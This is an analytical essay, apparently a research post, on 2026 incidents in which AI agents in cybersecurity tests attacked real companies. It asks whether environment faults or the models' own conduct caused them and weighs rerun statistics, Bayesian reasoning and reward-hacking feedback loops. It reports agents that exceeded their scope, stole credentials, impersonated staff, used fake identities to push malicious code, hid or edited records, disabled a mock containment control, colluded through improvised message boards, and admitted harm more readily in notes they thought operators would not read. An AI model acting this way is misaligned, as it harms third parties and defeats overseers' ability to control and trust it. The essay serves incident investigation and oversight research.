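The misconfiguration explanation requires that a false belief led to the attacks, but Anthropic's own July evidence supports this for only some of what happened. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real, so it cannot have continued because it believed the company was simulated. Anthropic replied that the model had assumed the company was part of the challenge. That would be a mistake about permission, and the prompt gave little reason for it. The model had been told it had no internet access, so finding a live company online showed that its instructions were wrong, but did not show that the company had agreed to an attack.

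Mythos 5 had worked out on its own which fact would make the upload wrong, but then relied on weak evidence to decide whether that fact was true. Anthropic conceded in the same post that the lengths the model went to "fall short of ideal behavior" whatever it believed, so a false belief can't fully excuse its conduct.

The research model's decision to stop seems to support Anthropic's view better. But Anthropic warned that the three incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and ran into different faults, which may explain why they behaved differently. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but it would need more tests to be confident. It still listed this model's decision among its grounds for "cautious optimism".

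### How Anthropic changed its judgment

The first revision came on August 31, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". These were motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence to keep a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the test had contributed to the models' behavior by giving them false information.

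On September 9, Anthropic went further and called the models' actions misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose. Anthropic was right to alert the victims quickly because they needed to replace stolen credentials, but its assessment of the models' alignment could have waited because the victims didn't need it.

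To find out what had driven the attacks, Anthropic reran each model from chosen points in its transcript, after changing some of what the model saw or had written. It then counted how often the model continued the attack. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
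| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
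| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.7 partly support the July account. The model's behavior depended little on whether the company was real but considerably on whether the model had permission, so a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the attack. But the model questioned its authorization unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked, it usually said it was authorized, but when then asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that nobody had.

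The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July account. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the stronger hints raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, doubting that belief should have made the attack less likely. The plain statement did stop the upload, which shows that the model was not wholly indifferent to real harm, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

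Anthropic also showed the output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the model had recognized only about 1% as real during the run. Anthropic took the gap as a sign of bias. But Anthropic probably caused some of the gap itself, because the separate copies saw no prompt telling them that the internet was off.

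In another test, which doesn't have this weakness, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model answered that they might in up to 88% of its responses. That fell to near zero by the time it published the package, although it had seen more evidence in between that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% of answers against 13%) when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal states suggested some doubt that the model hadn't written down, but Anthropic treats those results as weak.

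The reruns of the research model weakened the most hopeful part of the July post. When restarted from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic says a small chance of stopping at each step could still make an eventual stop likely if the chances are independent, but it doesn't know whether they are. In another test, Anthropic gave the model a command for quitting a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is good evidence for the operational side of the explanation, because a way to quit would probably have prevented this intrusion.

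All these reruns have limits. Anthropic could not reproduce the original environments perfectly and relied on AI graders to sort the results. Also, a model placed in the middle of an attack may simply continue it.

Anthropic therefore also built a simulated challenge from scratch, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for Claude Opus 5. The absolute rates mean little, because the test software tries to provoke bad behavior and the models are right when they call the setting fake. The difference between models is more informative, since all of them faced the same kind of broken task. Anthropic traced part of the difference to its decision to leave out training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these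 exercises, but released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection does not explain the actions.

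Anthropic still says that a configuration error was the "proximate cause" of the incidents and that proper isolation would have prevented them. In September it added that the error had exposed a second failure, in the models, that its testing before release had missed. It qualified this finding by saying that the models had kept to their assigned tasks, worked alone and not hidden what they did.

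### The incident that the first search missed

The September assessment disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In July Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review.

This run began when the model mistakenly gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. The model recognized this and tried to abort the run, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it reached the internet by the same route the research model later used, found a machine belonging to an outside party and read a password in a file there. It used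 the password to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings to make its access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

Anthropic finds this case less worrying than the other three, mainly because the model kept trying to stop. The fault explanation is strongest here, because the developers would have wanted the model to stop and their software prevented it. But being unable to quit didn't force the model to break into somebody else's machine, since it could have kept failing inside the test. Anthropic found that 87% of the model's reasoning passages described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated. The model's reasoning never mentioned a simulation, so the explanation Anthropic gave in July would not have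 fitted this case.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the method works, but the method could still have missed others.

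The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but Anthropic's monitoring focused on its own coding agents. For evaluations, Anthropic generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admits that the biggest gap in its monitoring was tests run by outside companies.

### Meta's and Google's incidents

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. Gold reported for CNN that a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had inadvertently given the model internet access. CTV News quoted Meta as saying that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

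Meta confirmed the incident hours after The Information published Mann's article, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The article identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed source who said it had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta's statements to reporters mention the break-in but no changes. If the source is right, the open connection explains how the model reached those systems but not why it changed them.

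Meta added that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had in earlier cases. This comparison is not very informative, because Anthropic's models had behaved quite differently from one another, and one had carried on after identifying its target as real. The comparison was reassuring in early August, when Anthropic was still describing its incidents as mainly operational. To judge Muse Spark's conduct, a reader would need to know its instructions, what it wrote about the target and whether it stopped on its own.

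Even less is public about Google's case. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, but it did not give the model, date or target for Google's. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* did not include Google when it listed the affected labs in August, so Google probably disclosed its incident later. These reports don't give enough detail to judge how Google's model behaved.

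OpenAI is on the list for an event separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began on OpenAI's own systems. CyberScoop identified the OpenAI model in the Irregular tests as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Irregular's explanation

In August, Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access had been "unintentionally" available and that all the public disclosures referred to one underlying issue, which it had already fixed. It focused on the test whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. It said its engineers normally check invented names against existing companies and websites, but missed this match because the real site was not widely known.

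The post explains why nobody caught the problem sooner. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Ordinary security monitoring has limited use because a model in a hacking test is supposed to look like an attacker.

Irregular argued that the episode revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behavior, because the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That addresses the models' ability but leaves open why any of them chose to attack the site, and Irregular's own description makes the choice look odd. Its instructions gave the models the internal network addresses where they would find the simulated target. Most runs stayed there, but a handful of models went after the real site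 "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic's statement that it had set no limits on where to look is compatible with this, but the models had more guidance than the July post suggests.

Outside experts sharply criticized the post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the name collision: human oversight, an obscure website, and the risk that someone registers a matching name after the test is built. Each calls for a different remedy, and Irregular didn't say which explanation applied. Woodward added that outsiders couldn't check any of the post's claims because it didn't include dates or the number of incidents.

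Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, repeated the explanation at a Bloomberg event in London in November. He said that, because of an error, "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". Bloomberg reported that he attributed the attacks to human error and time pressure, and blamed the configuration of the tests rather than models subverting safeguards. He said the fix was very straightforward and took less than a day.

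Lahav is right that these models did not have to defeat any safeguard to get online, and Anthropic agrees. But the alignment concern is broader than how they got online. By November, Anthropic had published evidence that some of its models had continued despite strong signs that they were attacking real systems, and a correct network setting would have hidden that tendency without removing it.

### What is still unpublished, and who benefits

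Neither Irregular nor Anthropic has explained exactly how the internet connection came to be open, and Bloomberg noted that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. Anthropic has described both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, and Lahav used similar words. A misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had different ideas of what the test should allow, while a misconfiguration would mean that they agreed on a sealed network and somebody built it wrong. Irregular maintains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, which makes a misunderstanding plausible but doesn't confirm it.

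Anthropic has been much more open. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR broad access to its records and staff. But it has withheld the transcripts of the other July incidents to protect the organizations involved, and it declined to name those organizations when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked.

Each party had something to gain from blaming the test environment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings at expected values of more than $1 trillion, and a company in that position would much prefer a faulty test to a faulty model. Anthropic's July post also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. Blaming Irregular let Meta place the fault outside the company. Irregular accepted the blame, but the labs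 are its customers, and an explanation that clears their models and describes the fault as quickly fixed harms Irregular less than most alternatives would.

These interests don't make the accounts false, but Anthropic's September revision deserves more weight than its July post because the revision went against the company's commercial interest. However, Anthropic used the revised findings to argue for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, a policy it already supported.

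Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic on August 10 for logs and details of the incidents. On September 2 he wrote that it had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether it could affirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not addressed his question about whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, and whose job it was to look for it. If somebody did notice, the intrusions would not count as an unseen cause in the sense used earlier, and the case would be more like OpenAI's, where an internal team noticed unauthorized communication among agents in late May.

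## How a faulty environment and a model's own conduct combine to cause an incident

Anthropic now says that a configuration error was the proximate cause of its intrusions and that the error also exposed a failure in its models. The two claims are compatible, as a small case from OpenAI's training runs shows.

OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of exactly noon on April 22, 2025, but the site gave the agent no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings broadly and found that its browser ran with administrator privileges. According to OpenAI, it used those privileges to take control of the machine and changed the time.

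The incident had three necessary causes, meaning conditions without which it would not have occurred. The site had no time setting; if it had, the agent would presumably have used it. The browser ran with excessive privileges, without which the agent could not have taken control in this way. And the agent used those privileges instead of replying that it had no means of setting the time. The first two causes are environment faults, and the third is model conduct. An engineer who records browser permissions as the root cause has identified a real fault worth repairing, but the agent's decision was also a necessary cause.

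The general argument runs as follows:

1. An environment fault is a necessary cause if the incident would not have happened with the fault repaired and the same model at work.
2. The model's conduct is a necessary cause if the incident would not have happened in the same faulty environment with a model that acted differently.
3. These claims concern different changes to the situation, so both can be true of one incident.
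4. Finding a necessary fault therefore doesn't rule out the model's conduct as a cause, and finding bad conduct doesn't rule out the fault.

Removing either the fault in the environment or the model's conduct would have prevented the whole incident, so a large role for the fault doesn't mean the model had a small one. When Anthropic first called its incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, it treated the two as if blame for one reduced blame for the other.

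Causing an incident isn't the same as misbehaving, and this reasoning may make the model a cause of almost everything. An agent that runs out of memory while installing software is also a necessary cause of the crash, but that shouldn't prompt an alignment investigation. Even the agent that changed the post's time could be defended on the grounds that its instructions demanded that exact time. A lab needs to know whether a better-behaved model would have acted differently, and whether this model would act the same way again.

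### Two replacement tests

A lab can investigate both questions by repairing the environment or changing the model, only one at a time, and running the situation again.

| Test | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, repair the environment | The behavior stops | The fault was necessary for this incident | Whether the model would do the same on meeting a different fault |
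| Keep the model, repair the environment | The behavior continues | The model does this without that fault | Whether the repair missed a second fault |
| Keep the environment, change the model | The behavior stops | The faulty environment was not enough by itself | Whether the new model held back or merely lacked the skill |
| Keep the environment, change the model | The behavior continues | The environment draws this behavior from more than one model | Whether the models share a bad tendency or the behavior was reasonable |

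If an agent has an impossible task and a way onto the internet, staff could repair the setup by making the task solvable, closing the way out, or telling the agent plainly that the internet is off limits. Only making the task solvable removes the agent's reason to look for another route. Closing the way out prevents the harm, but the agent may keep trying, as OpenAI's agents did when they made three failed attempts to get through the rebuilt package server. A replay should therefore count attempts as well as successes.

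The lab should also replay the episode many times. If a model crosses a limit in 1 run out of 100, there is about an 82% chance that 20 replays will all be clean. It takes roughly 300 clean replays in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, so a lab learns very little from two. The replays must also use the same version of the model, since further training can change how it behaves.

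Changing the model also changes the level of skill. OpenAI has described a model that was given a task with conflicting instructions and spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could post a result publicly. Earlier models were less persistent and gave up on that part of the task, according to a summary by StudioMeyer, a company blog. The comparison shows that the sandbox's flaw didn't cause the escape by itself, but it doesn't show that the earlier models respected the limit, because they may have just stopped sooner. Anthropic's three July incidents are even harder to compare, because the models' tasks differed too.

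### What OpenAI's environment contributed

The best evidence for the environment's role comes from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. These figures imply that an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

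An unsolved task may still be solvable. Ajeya Cotra of METR said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the benchmark's creators consider roughly 30–40% of the tasks impossible, because the software flaw the agent is supposed to use doesn't give it enough access to reach the flag. If at least 30% of the tasks have no solution, models can't have properly solved the 78% that OpenAI counted. Models may have reached some of those answers by unintended routes, or the creators' estimate may be too high.

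Impossible tasks may have led agents astray partly by keeping them working for longer. An agent stops once it finishes a solvable task, but it keeps working on an impossible one and has more time to find something it shouldn't. OpenAI reported that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow.

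The environment's faults were not enough by themselves to cause the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the agents' behavior on site at OpenAI, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 1,200 took part in the main message board. If there were at least 20,000 agents and the tasks were spread evenly among them, more than 4,000 had one of the unsolved tasks, so most of those never joined. Some of them may have run out of time or never noticed the board, so this doesn't prove restraint.

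OpenAI also tried something close to the first replacement test. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, then ran it with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from its public products. OpenAI reported that the rate "can drop over 100x" compared with the sparse prompts it uses for research models. It called the experiments preliminary and didn't give the starting rate or the number of runs. It also attributed the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another.

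Even a rough hundredfold drop would be large, and it means a model's setting can greatly affect its behavior. But OpenAI chose the sparse prompt deliberately, so it isn't a bug, and the production prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds. The drop therefore shows that the model can mostly keep to limits when its harness and instructions steer it that way. Because OpenAI changed the two together, the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. It also gives no reason to think the model is no longer inclined to break into infrastructure when nobody tells it not to.

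### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% quickly joined it, even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

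The impossible tasks also explain only part of the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could generate the flag for any of their tasks, so they already had the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag by the wrong route. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. If the outside researchers are right, the faulty tasks explain why the agents started looking for a shortcut, but by the time of the attack the agents were trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

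At least 20% of the agents in the researchers' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, so this is weaker evidence that they wanted to escape oversight. It is still evidence about their conduct, because an agent that thinks its method is allowed has little reason to rewrite the record of what it did.

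OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Impossible tasks are an environment fault, and persistence is a trait of the model. The messages are harder to classify, because each one is part of the environment for the agent that reads it, but another agent chose to write it. An investigator who looks at one transcript at a time could blame the environment in every case and miss that other agents wrote the messages.

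### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test mentioned earlier is a useful comparison because AISI left the internet connection open on purpose, so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

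In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

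According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the environment fault was an error in the prompt that, in a number of runs, marked the intended entry point as out of scope. This led the agent to believe that it had no way to solve the challenge within its permitted scope. The prompt also listed which networks the agents could attack, but it did not include instructions on how they could use the public internet or explicitly rule out deceiving people.

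Only some of the runs had the faulty prompt, so AISI could see what agents did without it. It concluded that near-impossible tasks may push models toward more transgressive solutions, but that "this does not fully explain the behaviours", because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. In the first replacement test, this is the result that counts most against the model. A comparison of the rates for each kind of run would make the evidence even stronger, because the fault could have made the behavior much more common without being necessary for it.

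The runs also come close to the second test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Based on AISI's totals, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, so the same general setup did not produce the same behavior in every model. The comparison is fair only if the models had a similar mix of networks and prompts. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

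The zeros for the other models deserve even less weight. If those five models shared their 44 runs evenly, each had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs roughly one time in eight.

AISI can't be certain when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. The agent disguised its earlier activity, which shows that it expected the maintainer to object, but it might have done the same if it believed the maintainer was part of a simulation.

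### An impossible task on purpose

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, deliberately gave agents an impossible task to see what they would do. It asked them to obtain the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the problems did not exist. Trajectory Labs also told the agents repeatedly in the prompt never to stop or give up. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not verify this independently.

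On October 20 about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator credentials and the benchmark's private evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a "hotline" for messaging its staff. According to the Russian-language site AndreyEx (2026), the agents made 36,411 requests to the decoy and sent 487 messages over the next three hours, some of them from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity in the agents' transcripts and alerted Epoch AI the next morning. Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents accessed no private data.

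The two organizations moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. By October 23, some agents had recognized that the site was a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly. When Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, one agent switched to another address. When Trajectory Labs blocked all direct connections, an agent retrieved the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service. In another round, which began on October 26, this time with Epoch AI's agreement, the agents reached the live site again and used the same tactics.

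Trajectory Labs then cut off the internet completely and gave the agents a mock control that appeared to be blocking their connection. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs. Three runs is a small sample, since a model that disabled the control only 40% of the time would still do so in all three runs about once in every 16 sets of three. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reported that Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on November 2.

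The episode is strong evidence that containment alone doesn't remove the behavior. Trajectory Labs tightened the network controls several times, and agents kept looking for a way around them. But this is only half of the first replacement test, because the task was still impossible and the agents were still under orders never to give up. A run with solvable problems, or without those orders, would have shown how much these conditions mattered. The second test would also have required running another model in the same environment.

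The prompt makes it harder to judge the agents' conduct. An operator who orders an agent never to stop removes its most responsible option, reporting that the problems don't exist. Yet IT之家 reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* that Trajectory Labs never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. An agent that claims to be an Epoch AI employee isn't making an honest mistake about who it is. Trajectory Labs also admitted that it had begun the test without Epoch AI's consent and had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards.

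The agents in this episode used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had, and AISI's agents left notes for one another in public. Models from different developers seem to leave each other messages when they are stuck and have somewhere to write. The cause may be something the environments have in common, but it could equally be a tendency the models share.

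### How much finding a fault should change the diagnosis

Most labs can't run hundreds of replays for every alert, so they have to decide from partial evidence whether a case deserves more work. They often stop investigating once they find an environment fault. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why finding a fault usually shouldn't end the investigation.

Suppose that 1% of anomalies reflect a repeatable tendency in the model to cross limits, while the rest are plain faults. Staff then notice a telling feature in one case, such as a passage where the agent mentions a rule just before breaking it. The feature appears in 40% of tendency cases and in 1% of plain faults. Next, an engineer finds that the environment was broken. Some environment fault is present in 90% of tendency cases and 98% of plain faults. For 10,000 anomalies, the counts are:

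| Evidence so far | Tendency cases | Plain faults | Chance of a tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anomaly | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| It has the telling feature | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| The environment also had a fault | 36 | 97 | 27% |

The same calculation works with odds. The starting odds of a tendency are 1 to 99. The telling feature is 40 times as common in tendency cases, so it multiplies the odds by 40, raising them to 0.404. The fault multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, lowering them to 0.371, a chance of 27%.

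Finding the fault hardly changes the estimate because faults are almost as common in tendency cases as in plain ones. That part of the example is realistic, since nearly every incident described so far involved some environment fault, including those in which the models behaved worst. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If faults were only half as common in tendency cases as in plain ones, the chance of a tendency would fall from 29% to 17%, still far above the starting estimate. A thorough search that found no fault would be much more informative, because it would leave four tendency cases against about two plain ones, or a chance of 67%.

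The calculation assumes that the feature and the fault are independent within each group. Among plain faults, for example, the suspicious feature must be no more common when the environment is broken than when it isn't. This assumption can fail when the fault itself produces the feature. Suppose the engineer finds a logging bug that mixed another program's commands into the agent's transcript. If such a bug is present in 60% of the plain faults that have the suspicious feature and in 5% of the tendency cases that have it, the chance of a tendency drops from 29% to about 3%. Staff should therefore check whether the fault explains the suspicious feature, not just whether the environment was broken.

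An investigation is justified when the probability of a tendency, multiplied by the expected loss that investigating could prevent if the tendency exists, exceeds the cost of investigating. If an investigation cost $20,000, for example, a 27% probability would justify it when the preventable loss was more than about $74,000. At 29% the threshold would be about $70,000, so finding the fault has barely changed the decision. At the original 1% it would have been $2 million.

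Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and losses such as a break-in at another company are hard to quantify. The rule is still useful because it makes staff state their assumptions. To close a case with a telling feature, they have to argue that the tendency is very unlikely, that it would do little damage, or that investigating it would be very expensive, and finding that the sandbox was misconfigured doesn't establish any of these.

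### When a plain fault is the right explanation

Many anomalies are plain faults, and a lab that treated all of them as possible misalignment would soon have no time for the serious ones. Bugs or misconfiguration are the most convincing explanation when the agent lacked the information it needed to act properly. Google's account of its incident in Irregular's tests nearly fits that description. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* (2026) reported that Gemini got into three companies' systems by guessing credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test", and stopped in all three cases.

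Anthropic first gave a similar explanation, but its later reruns undermined it. Missing information excuses an agent's behavior only if the agent behaves differently when given that information. A lab that offers this excuse should test it by giving the agent the missing information, as Anthropic eventually did.

A fault in the environment is also a fair explanation when the agent crossed no limit it knew of. The OpenAI agent that left the first note on the package server in May used only a login it had been given, so the shared login looks like the main problem. By July, however, agents were joining an attack they recognized as out of scope.

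Unwritten limits are harder to judge. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It seems reasonable to expect a capable model to know that it shouldn't invent colleagues to pressure a stranger, as an employer would expect of a new recruit. It is much less reasonable to expect a model to guess which of two servers belongs to its test.

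Finally, the behavior may disappear when the lab replays the task in a working environment. This supports the plain-fault reading if the lab runs the replay enough times and leaves the improper route open to the agent. Even then, the result is evidence only about environments that work. Training and testing environments break often, so a model that behaves well until something breaks will get many more chances to behave badly. The replay is most convincing when the agent's actions in the broken environment were also defensible. To run it, the lab needs the original instructions, the same version of the model and a copy of the environment from before the repair, which a team in a hurry to restart its runs may not have kept.

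## What repairs and further training do to the evidence

When a team fixes a fault and moves on, it may lose the count of similar cases, their trend over time, the state of the model when it acted, and the chance to replay the event.

The way staff record cases can make the count of agents bypassing limits too low. If an agent gets around a broken download tool and an engineer records "download tool broken", a later search for agents that bypassed limits won't find the entry. Many similar cases may never have raised an alert, so a proper count also needs the transcripts of runs that looked normal. Anthropic could search for further intrusions because it had kept its transcripts, though its first search missed one.

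To see a trend, a lab needs that count at several points in training, along with the number of agents that encountered the same kind of fault. If the count rises from ten in May to twenty in June, the model may have become more willing to cross limits, or there may only have been twice as many faulty tasks.

Unless a lab keeps a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, from around the time of the event, staff can test only a later version that has learned from many more tasks.

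A replay also requires the agent's surroundings, which for OpenAI's agents included notes from other agents. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its switch to a new package server on July 6 had erased all the messages on the old board. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage the day before, so a copy may exist. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and no board activity from June 26 to July 6. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical step. An agent given the new, empty server would face a different situation from the one agents faced in June.

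### How training rewards a way around a fault

An unrepaired fault can change the model as well as reveal something about it. During reinforcement learning, an agent given a broken task may search for another way to finish and find one the designers did not intend. If the result passes the grader, the agent is rewarded, and training makes the model slightly more likely to use the same method again.

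OpenAI found this pattern when it investigated the origins of the Hugging Face breach. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, though it could send the program inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the program into its submission and earned a positive reward. The agent that took control of its machine to set a post's time to noon also earned a positive reward. The two tasks had different faults. The library task could be solved as intended but also allowed a shortcut, while the posting task had no permitted solution, so an honest report of failure would presumably have earned nothing.

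A simplified calculation shows how the loop develops. Let *p* be the probability that an agent takes the unintended route when it meets the fault, and assume that otherwise it reports that it can't finish. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the log-odds of *p*, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for the route − reward for the report)

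If the route earns 1 and the report earns 0, *p* rises slowly at first and then quickly. Starting from 1%, more than half of the training needed to reach 10% goes into getting from 1% to 2%. Getting from 10% to 50% then takes about a seventh as long as getting from 1% to 10%. So the early cases are rare and easy to dismiss at the stage when the trend would take the least work to stop. Real training is messier, since agents have many more options and some training methods shorten the slow start by giving rare successes extra weight.

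The formula also implies that once a repair stops agents from meeting the fault, this part of training no longer pushes *p* up or down, so the model keeps whatever readiness it had learned. If the grader instead gave the same reward for an accurate report of a broken task as for a finished task, the difference in rewards would be zero and the loop would never start.

Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents got their flags, so agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting flags they had worked out improperly. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but a training task with the same kind of grader would have rewarded agents for cheating.

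### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. The vast majority of the cheating involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut.

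Two other findings are more directly relevant to the breach. Over one training run that contributed to the main research model, agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks. OpenAI found this behavior particularly common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or faulty. In one contributing run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply.

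OpenAI also says the communication began when agents wrote notes into shared systems, either as a form of memory or to test how the systems worked. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread from there to improvised channels. Training then reinforced the habit, which OpenAI says probably made it more obvious to the agents in July that they could use the package server as a message board.

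The commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* describes the result as a feedback loop in which persistent models trained while a message board was active and so became more misaligned. OpenAI's report supports the outline of this claim, since it confirms that the training overlapped with the board's activity and that the use of improvised channels was reinforced. But it doesn't establish how much of the July behavior came from the board and how much the model would have learned anyway.

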